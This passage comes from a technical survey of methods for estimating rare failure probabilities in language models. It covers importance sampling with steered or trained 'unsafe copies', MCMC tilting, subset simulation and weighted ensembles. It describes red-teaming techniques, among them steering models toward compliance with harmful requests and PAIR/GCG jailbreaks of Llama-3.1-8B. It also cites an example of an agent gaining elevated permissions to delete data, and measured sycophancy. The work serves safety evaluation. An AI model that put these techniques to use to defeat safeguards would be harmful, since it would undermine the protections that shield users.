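If every hit has the same weight, v is zero and only the hit rate matters. This was the case in the six-slot example, where r = 1/64 gives √(63/n). So length alone does no harm if the proposal makes every hit more likely by about the same factor. That is difficult when thousands of texts count as hits. Yang and colleagues use the term under-coverage when a proposal gives some hits too little probability compared with the others. Those hits rarely appear in a sample, and they have very large weights when they do.

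### A steered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use an unsafe copy of the tested model as the proposal. They make the copy by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it generates text. They find the direction by comparing average activations on contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so the copy needs no training. Stronger steering produces more hits, but the copy's wording becomes less like the original's, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

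Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original:

- **Mixing:** at each step, the proposal draws the next token from a weighted average of the two models' distributions, in which the original has share α. No single ratio can then exceed 1/α.
- **Switching:** the unsafe copy writes only the first t tokens and the original model finishes the answer. All later ratios are exactly 1, so the weight depends on t tokens, however long the answer is.

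Mixing token by token protects less against large importance weights than defensive mixing, which works on whole samples. With α = 0.5, each token's ratio is at most 2, but twenty such ratios can multiply to about a million. Switching to the original model after the opening words limits the number of ratios, and works best when those words largely determine whether the answer will be harmful.

A simple example shows how many runs this could save. Suppose the original model opens one answer in 10,000 with a particular compliant phrase, and half of those answers are harmful, so π(x) is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The unsafe copy writes the phrase half the time, and the original model then writes the rest of the answer. A quarter of the runs then produce harmful answers, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 500 runs give a relative error of 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than three million runs for the same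 accuracy. Real models can begin to comply in many ways, each with its own weight, so the actual savings are much smaller.

The tester must choose the steering strength, α and t. Angell and colleagues generate answers to 10% of the requests under randomly chosen settings and then apply the cross-entropy method. For each combination of settings, they compute how probable it makes the harmful answers already collected, counting each answer by its importance weight. They use the best-scoring combination for the proposal on all requests. Trying another combination requires rescoring stored answers, which takes much less computation than generating new ones. With 500 samples per request, the chosen proposal had a smaller error than versions with other steering strengths on every model tested.

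### How well the steered copy works

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the proposal for each of the 313 harmful requests, and most of the resulting estimates agreed well with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling matches the larger samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

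The reference values are uncertain at that level. Ten hits in 10,000 answers give a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. A single hit gives an interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a range of more than two orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no hits in the reference sample. The rarest events that remain are therefore those that plain sampling happened to find, and their reference values tend to be too high. The comparison supports a 10- to 20-fold saving at probabilities that plain sampling can still reach, but gives little information about rarer failures.

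Some estimates are far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method gave 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. No feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm the Phi-4 estimate. Importance sampling usually underestimates the probability when the sample is too small, so a value this low may only mean that the sample missed the hits that contribute most to π(x).

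Angell and colleagues also tested two failures that can occur in reply to harmless requests: sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, where it makes up facts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading prompts for each failure. One hallucination prompt is a request to describe the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the failure being tested and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit if both scores were at least 50. The coherence score matters because strong steering can produce garbled text.

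Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these prompts. But Angell and colleagues chose prompts likely to provoke the failures, because π(x) for a typical harmless prompt is too small for 10,000 ordinary answers to provide a reference value.

All these experiments used single questions and models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, often thousands of tokens. For a conversation, it would have to cover every turn the model writes, and the tester would also need a simulated user. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but did not test them. Switching early would limit the number of ratios but help little if the decision to misbehave comes late in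 the text.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues train the unsafe copy instead of steering it. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the copy's parameters until the rare event becomes common. The trained copy is still a language model, so it can generate answers and compute the exact probability of each one, which is needed to calculate the importance weights.

A yes-or-no verdict guides this training poorly because almost every answer gets a no at the start. The method therefore keeps the definition of the event but guides the search with a separate, smooth signal that the tester can compute for any answer. If the event is that a certain word appears, for example, the signal can be the log-probability that the copy assigns to that word, averaged over steps. Training can increase this average before the word has ever appeared.

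The signal does not have to match the event exactly. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards the delete command alone also makes attempts without the permissions more likely. The judge later rejects those attempts, so they only waste samples. A signal that is too narrow is worse, because it leaves some hits with very large weights and no later step corrects this.

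Training runs in rounds:

1. The current copy writes a batch of answers. At the start, it is identical to the original model.
2. The tester judges the answers and computes their importance weights.
3. A training step raises the search signal while penalising the copy for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. The tester adjusts the strength of the penalty according to the effective sample size, and the next round begins.

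The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which a small batch is enough to measure because it depends mainly on answers the copy generates often. The variance of the final estimate depends most on answers the copy rarely generates, and a small batch usually contains none of these. When Yang and colleagues penalised a measure closer to the variance, the weights became more uneven.

Step 4 uses the effective sample size of the whole batch until at least 10% of the answers are hits, then uses that of the hits alone. The effective sample size of the hits, divided by the number of hits, is 1/(1 + v). The target for this ratio is also 10%. The penalty gets stronger when the ratio is below the target and weaker when it is above. This adjustment keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to produce the event, but it can't detect hits that are missing from the batch.

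After 300 rounds of 128 answers, training stops. The tester draws new answers from the finished copy and applies the usual estimator.

### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In most of these events, a chosen token appears in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. The others require three tokens together, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier. The rarest events have probabilities of about 10⁻⁹.

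For the single-token events, they could compute accurate reference values because the model outputs the token's probability at every step, even when it samples a different token. The table shows how many runs each method needed for 95% of its repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference, with GPT-2 Small generating ten tokens. The last row gives averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo runs | Iterative Unalignment runs | Saving including training |
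|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| One rare token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |

Training takes 38,400 answers plus the parameter updates, so the method saves computing time only for rare events. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it reduced computing time by an average factor of more than 800 at all three lengths and every accuracy level compared. At 50 tokens, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten took an average of about 37 minutes on one GPU, while plain Monte Carlo would have taken more than 24 days.

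The estimates are still rough. With 128 answers sampled after training, the error on the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, an error of this size gives an estimate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2 for comparable single-token events. Events with three tokens in any order were harder than those with a fixed order, because the copy has to cover every ordering.

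The experiments also provide indirect evidence that training produces better proposals than steering. Yang and colleagues trained a restricted version that could only add one fixed vector to the model's activations, which resembles steering. On 50-token answers, it was less accurate than the version with adjustable parameters, and it lost more of its advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. The evidence is only indirect because they did not run Angell and colleagues' own method.

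A more serious limitation is that these events have an almost ideal search signal, because training can directly raise the probability of the token that has to appear. No comparable quantity exists for "explains how to make a toxic gas", and a signal based on a few typical phrases might miss most of the ways to write such an answer. In a small test of imperfect signals, Yang and colleagues applied a copy trained on the token "connect" to events that required additional tokens or allowed alternatives. The error grew as the event differed more from the one used in training. The results for probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ show that a trained copy can keep the importance weights reasonably well controlled when the signal is good, but they don't show that good signals exist for harmful behaviour.

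### Editing answers with MCMC

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, need neither a steered copy nor a trained one. They give each answer y a score s(y) and sample from a tilted version of the original distribution:

Q_b(y) = P(y)·exp(b·s(y)) / Z_b

The number b sets the strength of the tilt, and Z_b makes the probabilities add up to 1. MHIS uses the same kind of distribution over prompts. Here an MCMC walk moves through answers to one prompt:

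1. Cut the current answer at a random point and keep the part before the cut.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer. Accept it if its score is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise accept it with probability exp(b·(new score − old score)), and keep the old answer if it fails.

The acceptance rule contains no token probabilities because the original model writes the new endings, so its probabilities cancel out of the formula. The method therefore works with models available only through an API, if the API can continue a partly written answer.

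A single tilt covers only part of the range between ordinary answers and extreme ones, so Dorman and colleagues run the walk at ten strengths, starting with the weakest. They pool the results with ordinary samples and treat everything as one sample from a mixture of tilted distributions. An answer with score s then has the weight

w = 1 / Σ a_k·exp(b_k·s)/Z_k

where a_k is the share of samples taken at tilt b_k. The constants Z_k are unknown, but each is the average of exp(b_k·s) under the original model. The pooled samples can estimate that average too, which gives one equation per constant. Solving the equations together yields the constants and, with them, the probability of any range of scores. This only works if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores, since otherwise nothing links their weights.

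Dorman and colleagues applied the method to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length. The method used about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary answers and produced estimates for scores that none of those answers reached. No reference values exist for these scores. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues think these are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

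Strongly tilted walks sometimes got stuck. One stretch of extreme text repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and any new ending was likely to score lower, so the walk kept rejecting changes. The openings of answers also change slowly, because few cuts fall near the beginning and a cut there discards nearly all the text that produced the high score. This could be a particular problem for refusals, if the first few words determine whether the model complies.

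The score also has to rise gradually as answers get closer to being unsafe. If it is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones, all safe answers score the same, and the walk moves among them at random until it happens to reach an unsafe one. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score instead, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text. The event itself can still be yes-or-no, because the weights correct for whatever score guided the walk.

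### Choosing between the three methods

| Method | Access to the model | What the tester supplies | Lowest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Parameters and activations | Contrasting examples, a judge, and some hits for tuning | About 10⁻⁴, whole answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Parameters and gradients | A differentiable search signal and a judge | About 10⁻⁹, single tokens |
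| Dorman and colleagues | Answers and continuations only | A graded score | About 10⁻⁵, single tokens, as tested by Yang and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues object that steering requires examples of behaviour that is too rare to observe. The objection is strongest for behaviour that the tester can't produce on demand. To make a model refuse less, Angell and colleagues needed only harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect. For sycophancy and hallucination, they obtained examples by instructing the model to show the trait. A search signal needs no examples, but the tester must know enough about the behaviour to define a quantity that rises as the model approaches it. A graded score requires similar knowledge, but it doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a simple count or another model's rating.

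The methods also differ in how much compute they need to estimate the overall p, which averages π(x) over many prompts. Angell and colleagues tune one proposal and use it for every request. Yang and colleagues train a separate copy for each event and prompt. Training each copy took 45 minutes for Gemma-2 with only ten generated tokens, and at that rate 10,000 prompts would take more than 7,500 GPU-hours. Dorman and colleagues also run new walks for each prompt, and suggest that a proposal model fine-tuned on many prompts at once could reduce the compute needed.

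## Splitting and subset simulation over prompts

Splitting reaches failures in stages, whereas importance sampling needs a proposal under which failures are fairly common. The tester scores every prompt for closeness to the target event, keeps the best-scoring prompts, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this until many of the copies fail. Each stage might keep one prompt in ten, a fraction the tester can estimate well from a modest sample, and the product of these fractions is an estimate of p. Splitting uses no importance weights, so a few very large weights can't dominate the estimate.

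*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) dates splitting to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study how particles pass through matter. According to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), the idea came from unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project and attracted little further interest until the 1990s. Two later versions choose the stages automatically from the data. Au and Beck published subset simulation in 2001 to estimate the risk that an earthquake would bring down a tall building or a bridge, and Cérou and Guyader published adaptive multilevel splitting in 2007. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) treats them as one family of techniques under different names.

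### The algorithm

Let s(x) be the score of prompt x, and suppose that the target event occurs when the score reaches a value τ. Choose increasing levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with the last one equal to τ. A prompt that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}]

The algorithm estimates these factors one at a time:

1. Draw N prompts from D, run the model on each and record the scores.
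2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% of the prompts reach, or at τ if that is lower.
3. Record the fraction of prompts that reach the level, and discard the others.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N prompts again.
5. Move each copy by MCMC. Make a random change to the prompt, run the model, and accept the change only if the new score still reaches the level.
6. If the level is τ, stop before steps 4 and 5 and multiply the recorded fractions. Otherwise go back to step 2.

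Without step 5, the sample would soon consist of identical copies of a few prompts. The moves spread these copies over the whole region above the level. They must also visit prompts that are probable under D more often than improbable ones. If D picks the word in each slot independently, the tester can choose a slot and redraw its word from D. If the words are dependent, a valid move is harder to construct, but the tester still never needs the total probability of a prompt.

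Au and Beck designed their moves for inputs made of many independent numbers. Zuev (2015) explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that the walk first proposes a small change to each number and accepts or rejects it according to D alone. It then evaluates the combined result once and returns to the old input if the new one falls below the level. Each move therefore takes one run of the model, however many numbers it changes.

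The 10% in step 2 is a compromise. A smaller fraction means fewer levels but takes more samples to measure. Zuev reports that later studies confirmed that 10% is nearly optimal.

If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error of the product would be approximately

√( Σ (1 − p_k)/(N·p_k) )

where p_k is the k-th conditional probability. When every p_k is 0.1, each term equals 9/N and the number of levels is log₁₀(1/p). For p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error then takes 5,400 samples at each of six levels, or 32,400 in all. For p = 10⁻⁹ it takes 8,100 at each of nine levels, about 73,000 in all. Making the event a thousand times rarer raises the cost by a factor of 2.25, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need a thousand times as many runs.

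Zuev demonstrates this on an event with a known probability of 10⁻¹⁰, in which the sum of two normally distributed numbers exceeds 9. With 1,000 samples per level, the algorithm used 9,100 samples and estimated the probability as 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 58% too high, twice the typical error of about 29% that the formula predicts. Correlation between the samples could explain the larger error, but so could bad luck in a single run.

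### The six-slot example

In the six-slot model, the natural score is the number of slots that contain their trigger words. Suppose again that each trigger word adds 1 to the target logit, so the tester can work out the count from the logit without knowing the words.

| Trigger words present | Probability under D | Fraction of the previous level | Share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1% |
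| At least 2 | 0.114 | 0.244 | 3% |
| At least 3 | 0.0159 | 0.139 | 6% |
| At least 4 | 0.00127 | 0.080 | 12% |
| At least 5 | 0.000055 | 0.043 | 23% |
| All 6 | 0.000001 | 0.018 | 55% |

The terms (1 − p_k)/p_k add up to 98, so to get a relative error of 10% we need about 9,800 independent samples at each level, or 59,000 in all. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million. Importance sampling needed 6,300 with a proposal that favoured the trigger words. With 1,000 samples at each level, the relative error of subset simulation would be about 31%.

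More than half of the squared error comes from the last step, where only one prompt in 55 passes. The tester can't add a level between five and six trigger words, because the count is always a whole number. The example therefore needs nearly twice the 32,400 samples calculated for levels that exactly 10% of prompts pass.

### The cost of correlated samples

The MCMC samples are correlated, as in MHIS, and copies of the same survivor start out identical. If N samples at a level carry only as much information as N/c independent ones, the tester needs c times as many. With c = 3, the tester needs 177,000 samples instead of 59,000.

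Zuev explains that large moves usually push the score below the level, so the walk rejects them and repeats its current state. The walk accepts most small moves, but they hardly change the input. A good compromise is a step size at which the walk accepts 30% to 50% of the moves.

Correlation between successive states is mild in the six-slot model. Suppose the walk has reached prompts with at least five trigger words and redraws one random slot at a time. A prompt with five gains the sixth with probability 1/60 per move, and a prompt with all six loses one with probability 9/10. Hits therefore appear and disappear quickly. The correlation is only 1/12, so this level needs 18% more samples than it would with independent draws.

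The walk takes much longer to change which slot is empty because it must first fill that slot, which takes 60 moves on average. This delay does no harm here because all six slots behave alike. But if the model also failed on a second, unrelated set of six words, a walk near one set would practically never cross to the other. The share of samples near each set would then depend on which prompts happened to survive the early levels. Longer walks would help little, and the tester would need more samples from the start.

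### Tied scores

Automatic levels have another weakness when the score is a slot count. Some versions of subset simulation, including Zuev's, multiply the estimate by exactly 0.1 at every intermediate level. That is correct if all the scores are different, but prompts with the same number of trigger words have the same score.

In a sample of 10,000 prompts from the six-slot distribution, about 1,143 contain two or more trigger words, so the 1,000th and 1,001st highest-ranked prompts both score 2. Zuev's rule sets the level halfway between these scores, also at 2, and keeps only the prompts that score above it. Only the 1.6% with three or more trigger words remain, but the estimate falls by only a factor of ten. The same happens at later levels, and the final estimate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high.

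Keeping the prompts whose scores exactly equal the level causes the opposite problem. Once every prompt has at least three trigger words, only 8% have four or more, so the top 10% cutoff is 3 again. The algorithm keeps every prompt but still divides the estimate by ten. It may repeat this step many times before, by chance, at least 10% of the prompts have four or more trigger words.

The solution is to multiply by the fraction that actually survived, as in step 3 above, and to raise the level to the next distinct score whenever it would otherwise repeat.

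### Image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied adaptive splitting to small neural networks, mostly image classifiers, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, years before the work on language models. They sample random changes, up to a fixed size, to the pixels of one image and estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the result. The score is the highest wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit. It is negative when the network is right and reaches zero when a wrong class ties with the right one, so it both defines the event and measures how far a sample is from it.

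Their first test used a network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties it should satisfy. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a violation exists, had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain Monte Carlo took about three minutes per property and missed violations of eight of these properties, even with ten billion samples for each.

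To reduce correlation between samples, Webb and colleagues moved each of 10,000 samples 1,000 times at each level, which takes ten million runs of the network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more, and so did rarer events. On a larger network with two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever the event was common enough to compare them. Ten million runs per level is feasible for networks of this size, but not for a language model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

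If an event cannot happen, the levels get closer and closer to τ and the algorithm never stops on its own. Because the running estimate can only fall, Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. In one experiment this minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They warn that the method may miss failures that an adversary could exploit, because the inputs that cause them can have a probability under D that is below the minimum, or even exactly zero.

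### RareTrap: runaway answers

Small random changes are easy to define for pixels but not for text. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, therefore generate their prompts from continuous numbers. Their method, RareTrap, uses a second model, the surrogate, for its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens. It makes a prompt as follows:

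1. Draw 200 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, apply a rotation to the 200 numbers and convert the result into a point among the surrogate's token embeddings. The rotations are random but stay fixed for the whole run.
3. At each position, take the token whose embedding is nearest to the point, and join the 40 tokens into a text.

The same 200 numbers always give the same prompt, and a small change to them may change some of the tokens or none. Subset simulation can therefore sample the numbers with Au and Beck's method, and their normal distribution determines the probability of every prompt. The procedure doesn't require the tokens to form a sentence. It only needs the tested model's answers to the prompts, so it also works on commercial models through an API.

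Eshra and colleagues looked for runaway answers, which waste computing power. One target event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, scored by length. The other is an answer that repeats itself almost completely. They measure repetition as 1 minus the product of three fractions, which are the shares of distinct sequences among the answer's two-token, three-token and four-token sequences. The event occurs when this measure is at least 0.99.

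Each run starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 are hits, the fraction of hits is the estimate and the run ends. Otherwise the first level grows to 1,000 prompts, and the best 100 each start a chain that adds nine more states. Every later level therefore requires running the model 900 more times. The table gives selected results, all with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate.

| Model | At least 20,000 tokens | Almost complete repetition |
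|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 0.013 | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0061 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.00034 | not tested |

The open models used greedy decoding. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, sampled their answers, so their estimates average over answers as well as prompts. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts drawn from D. The blocked share fell to about 30% by the fourth level because a blocked prompt can't produce a long answer.

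Many of these events are not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the first 200 prompts were enough for an estimate. The lowest estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude at medium reasoning effort with a shorter limit of 6,000 tokens. It took 3,700 runs, in which plain Monte Carlo would produce fewer than one hit on average. If the samples were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 17%. If each chain of ten states carried only as much information as one independent sample, the error would be about 47%. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 140,000 runs for a 17% error and 20,000 for a 47% error, so the method reduces the number of runs by a factor of between 5 and 40.

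To check the method, Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the tests five times each and compared the results with plain Monte Carlo. In all four tests, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain Monte Carlo. They make no claim about accuracy at probabilities lower than those in these four tests.

Another of their experiments suggests that single runs can be off by more than the formula predicts. When they raised the length limit for four models, the estimate rose for two of them. For Nemotron-9B it went from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000, and for Qwen3-14B from 0.0039 at 20,000 to 0.0076 at 32,768. The true probability can't rise, because any answer that reaches 100,000 tokens has also passed 20,000. With independent samples, the Nemotron estimate would have an error of about 13%, far less than this difference. Either correlation made the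 estimates much noisier, or the runs used different random rotations and so had slightly different input distributions.

Ties remain an unsolved problem for RareTrap. Different numbers can yield the same prompt, and different prompts can yield answers of the same length, but the method multiplies by 0.1 at each intermediate level even then. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the estimates. In one test of Qwen3-14B with 100 numbers instead of 200, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, the same kind of stall as in the six-slot example. Eshra and colleagues report no probability for that test.

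The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B with another small model cut the estimated probability that Qwen3.8-27B repeats itself from 0.050 to 0.00088, a factor of 56. Each surrogate defines a different D, so both figures can be right. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the same surrogate when comparing models, and say the results do not estimate how often a model fails in real use.

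Answer length is also an unusually good score. In one test of OLMo-3-7B, the median answer was 69 tokens long at the first level. Among newly accepted prompts, the median was 651 tokens at the second level and 4,159 at the third. Prompts that produce fairly long answers are evidently close to prompts that produce extremely long ones. A backdoor with an exact trigger may give no such gradual signal, and RareTrap has not been tried on one.

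### SCARCE: a learned score

For many failures, nobody knows a good score in advance. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from examples of inputs that fail and inputs that don't. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network, and then builds a formula, called a ruler, that measures how close any embedding is to those of the failures. One ruler measures how far an embedding lies along the line from the average embedding of the inputs that don't fail to the average embedding of those that do. Another uses the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Subset simulation then uses the ruler as its score.

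As with steering, the tester needs examples before the estimation begins, and none exist for a behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

#### What the upper bound limits

Wang and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if the tester watches the running estimate and stops at any level. The ratio of the running estimate to the true probability of reaching the current level starts at 1. If the algorithm doesn't, on average, overestimate the fraction of samples that pass each level, the expected ratio can't grow from level to level. By Ville's inequality, the ratio then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with 95% confidence, the estimate is never more than 20 times the true value.

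The bound limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, which is at least one-twentieth of the estimate. Underestimates are more dangerous in safety testing, and the bound doesn't protect against them, because an estimate of zero satisfies it for any model. If a tester stops early, the bound applies only to reaching the intermediate level, which is more common than the failure itself.

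The condition about the fractions can also fail. SCARCE multiplies by a fixed 0.1 at each intermediate level, and Wang and colleagues concede that the resulting bias could go in either direction. They take the accuracy of their experiments as evidence that the condition held there. When the condition fails, the estimate can far exceed the bound, as in the hundredfold overestimate from tied slot counts.

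#### Handwritten digits

In the first experiment, a classifier reads randomly altered images of MNIST digits. A million plain samples for each of 100 images gave an average failure probability of 0.00403. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403. Conventional subset simulation, with settings from earlier work, gave 0.0096, and its mean error was roughly 400 to 500 times larger than with those five rulers.

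Much of the improvement in this comparison may come from better thresholds, since Wang and colleagues attribute the conventional method's poor result to badly placed ones. The failure rate of 0.4% is also high enough for plain Monte Carlo to reach a 10% relative error with about 25,000 samples, while the runs with rulers used between 660,000 and 715,000 per image. The experiment shows that a learned score can guide subset simulation correctly, but it doesn't test the method on failures too rare for plain Monte Carlo.

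#### Jailbreaks

The second experiment concerns jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attacking model uses the PAIR method to rewrite each harmful request over up to 20 turns. Llama-Guard-3-8B judges the answers, and an answer counts as a jailbreak if Llama-Guard gives a probability above 0.8 that it is unsafe. The embeddings come from Llama-Guard's activations.

The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn, and plain sampling can easily measure rates that high. Wang and colleagues make jailbreaks rare by assuming that only a fraction η of users are attackers and that the others never cause a jailbreak. With η = 0.001, the overall probability is between 0.00005 and 0.00025. This probability is small because of the assumed value of η, while the attack success rate, which is the uncertain part, is not small.

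They also correct for the difference between a high ruler score and an actual jailbreak. Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. They multiply the probability of a high score by precision and divide by recall to get the probability of a jailbreak. But measuring precision and recall requires a labelled set of attacks from the same distribution, and a tester who has one could estimate the success rate by counting the jailbreaks in it.

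For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the best ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values are uncertain by about 28%, so the experiment can't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference.

The old correction gave estimates about 42% too low on a different style of attack, based on the GCG method. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. A tester who faces an unfamiliar attack has no labelled examples for remeasuring them and would not know how large the error was.

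The choice of ruler mattered even more. The ruler with the smallest error on the digits had an average relative error of almost 4,000% on the jailbreaks, the worst of the six types tested. To choose a ruler without a reference value, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of normal and failing examples on each one. Across the six types, choosing by this divergence would have selected the best ruler, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.83. Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and six types is a very small sample.

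## Splitting while the text is being generated

When the prompt x is fixed, the tester can apply splitting while the model generates its answers. The goal is again to estimate π(x), the probability that x produces a hit. A language model writes one token at a time, so the tester can pause it after, say, 20 tokens, drop some of the partial answers, copy others and let the model continue. At temperature 1, the model draws new tokens for each copy, so the copies diverge without the MCMC moves that subset simulation needs. Subset simulation also has to run the model to the end on every prompt before it can score anything.

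### The ideal score for a half-written answer

Let the prefix z be the text written so far. The ideal score for a prefix is

ψ(z) = Pr[the finished answer is a hit, given that it begins with z]

Before the first token, ψ equals π(x). Once the answer is complete, ψ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. In between, ψ(z) is the average of the values it could take after the next token, weighted by the model's probability for each token. A single token can change ψ a lot. For example, when the request is for help with a fake ID, ψ is probably far higher after "I can provide" than after "I can't provide".

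The six-slot example also applies to answers. Suppose the model writes six words, each bad with probability 1/10, and the answer is a hit only if all six are bad. Then ψ starts at 10⁻⁶, grows tenfold with each bad word, and drops to zero at the first harmless one.

Nobody knows ψ for a real model, and a tester who did would not need to sample, because the value of ψ for the empty prefix is the probability they want to estimate. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) build an estimator on this fact in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. Along each sampled answer, it replaces the random change in score at every token with the average change over all possible next tokens. Its variance is zero with the exact ψ. With approximations to ψ learned from samples, it cut the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator by a median of 12%. That reduction was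 equivalent to sampling about 900,000 extra answers in their experiment, but its small size also shows how far a learned ψ can be from the real one.

### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues took the Weighted Ensemble algorithm from molecular simulation, where Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to study how proteins bind to each other. It keeps a fixed number N of half-written answers, called walkers, each with a weight:

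1. Start with N empty answers of weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model add the same number of tokens to every walker. The weights stay as they are.
3. Group the walkers into bins, so that prefixes with similar prospects of ending in a hit share a bin.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its walkers at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Then divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
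5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, without resampling after the last extension. The estimate is the total weight of the walkers that are hits.

A bin with few walkers gains copies and a crowded one loses some, but the total weight in each bin does not change.

In the six-word example, suppose the algorithm uses 1,000 walkers and two bins, one for answers with only bad words so far and one for the rest. After the first word, about 100 walkers are in the first bin, with a total weight of 0.1. Resampling turns them into 500 walkers of weight 0.0002 each. After the second word, about 50 of these are still in the first bin, with a total weight of 0.01, and resampling again makes 500. After the sixth word, there are about 50 hits of weight 2 × 10⁻⁸ each, which add up to 10⁻⁶. The relative error is about 31%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about ten million answers to reach the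 same error, while this algorithm generates only as much text as 1,000 answers contain.

#### Why the bins can't bias the estimate

The sum over all walkers of weight times ψ starts at π(x), because every walker is empty at first and the weights add up to 1. Extending the walkers leaves the expected sum unchanged, because ψ(z) is the average of its values after the next tokens.

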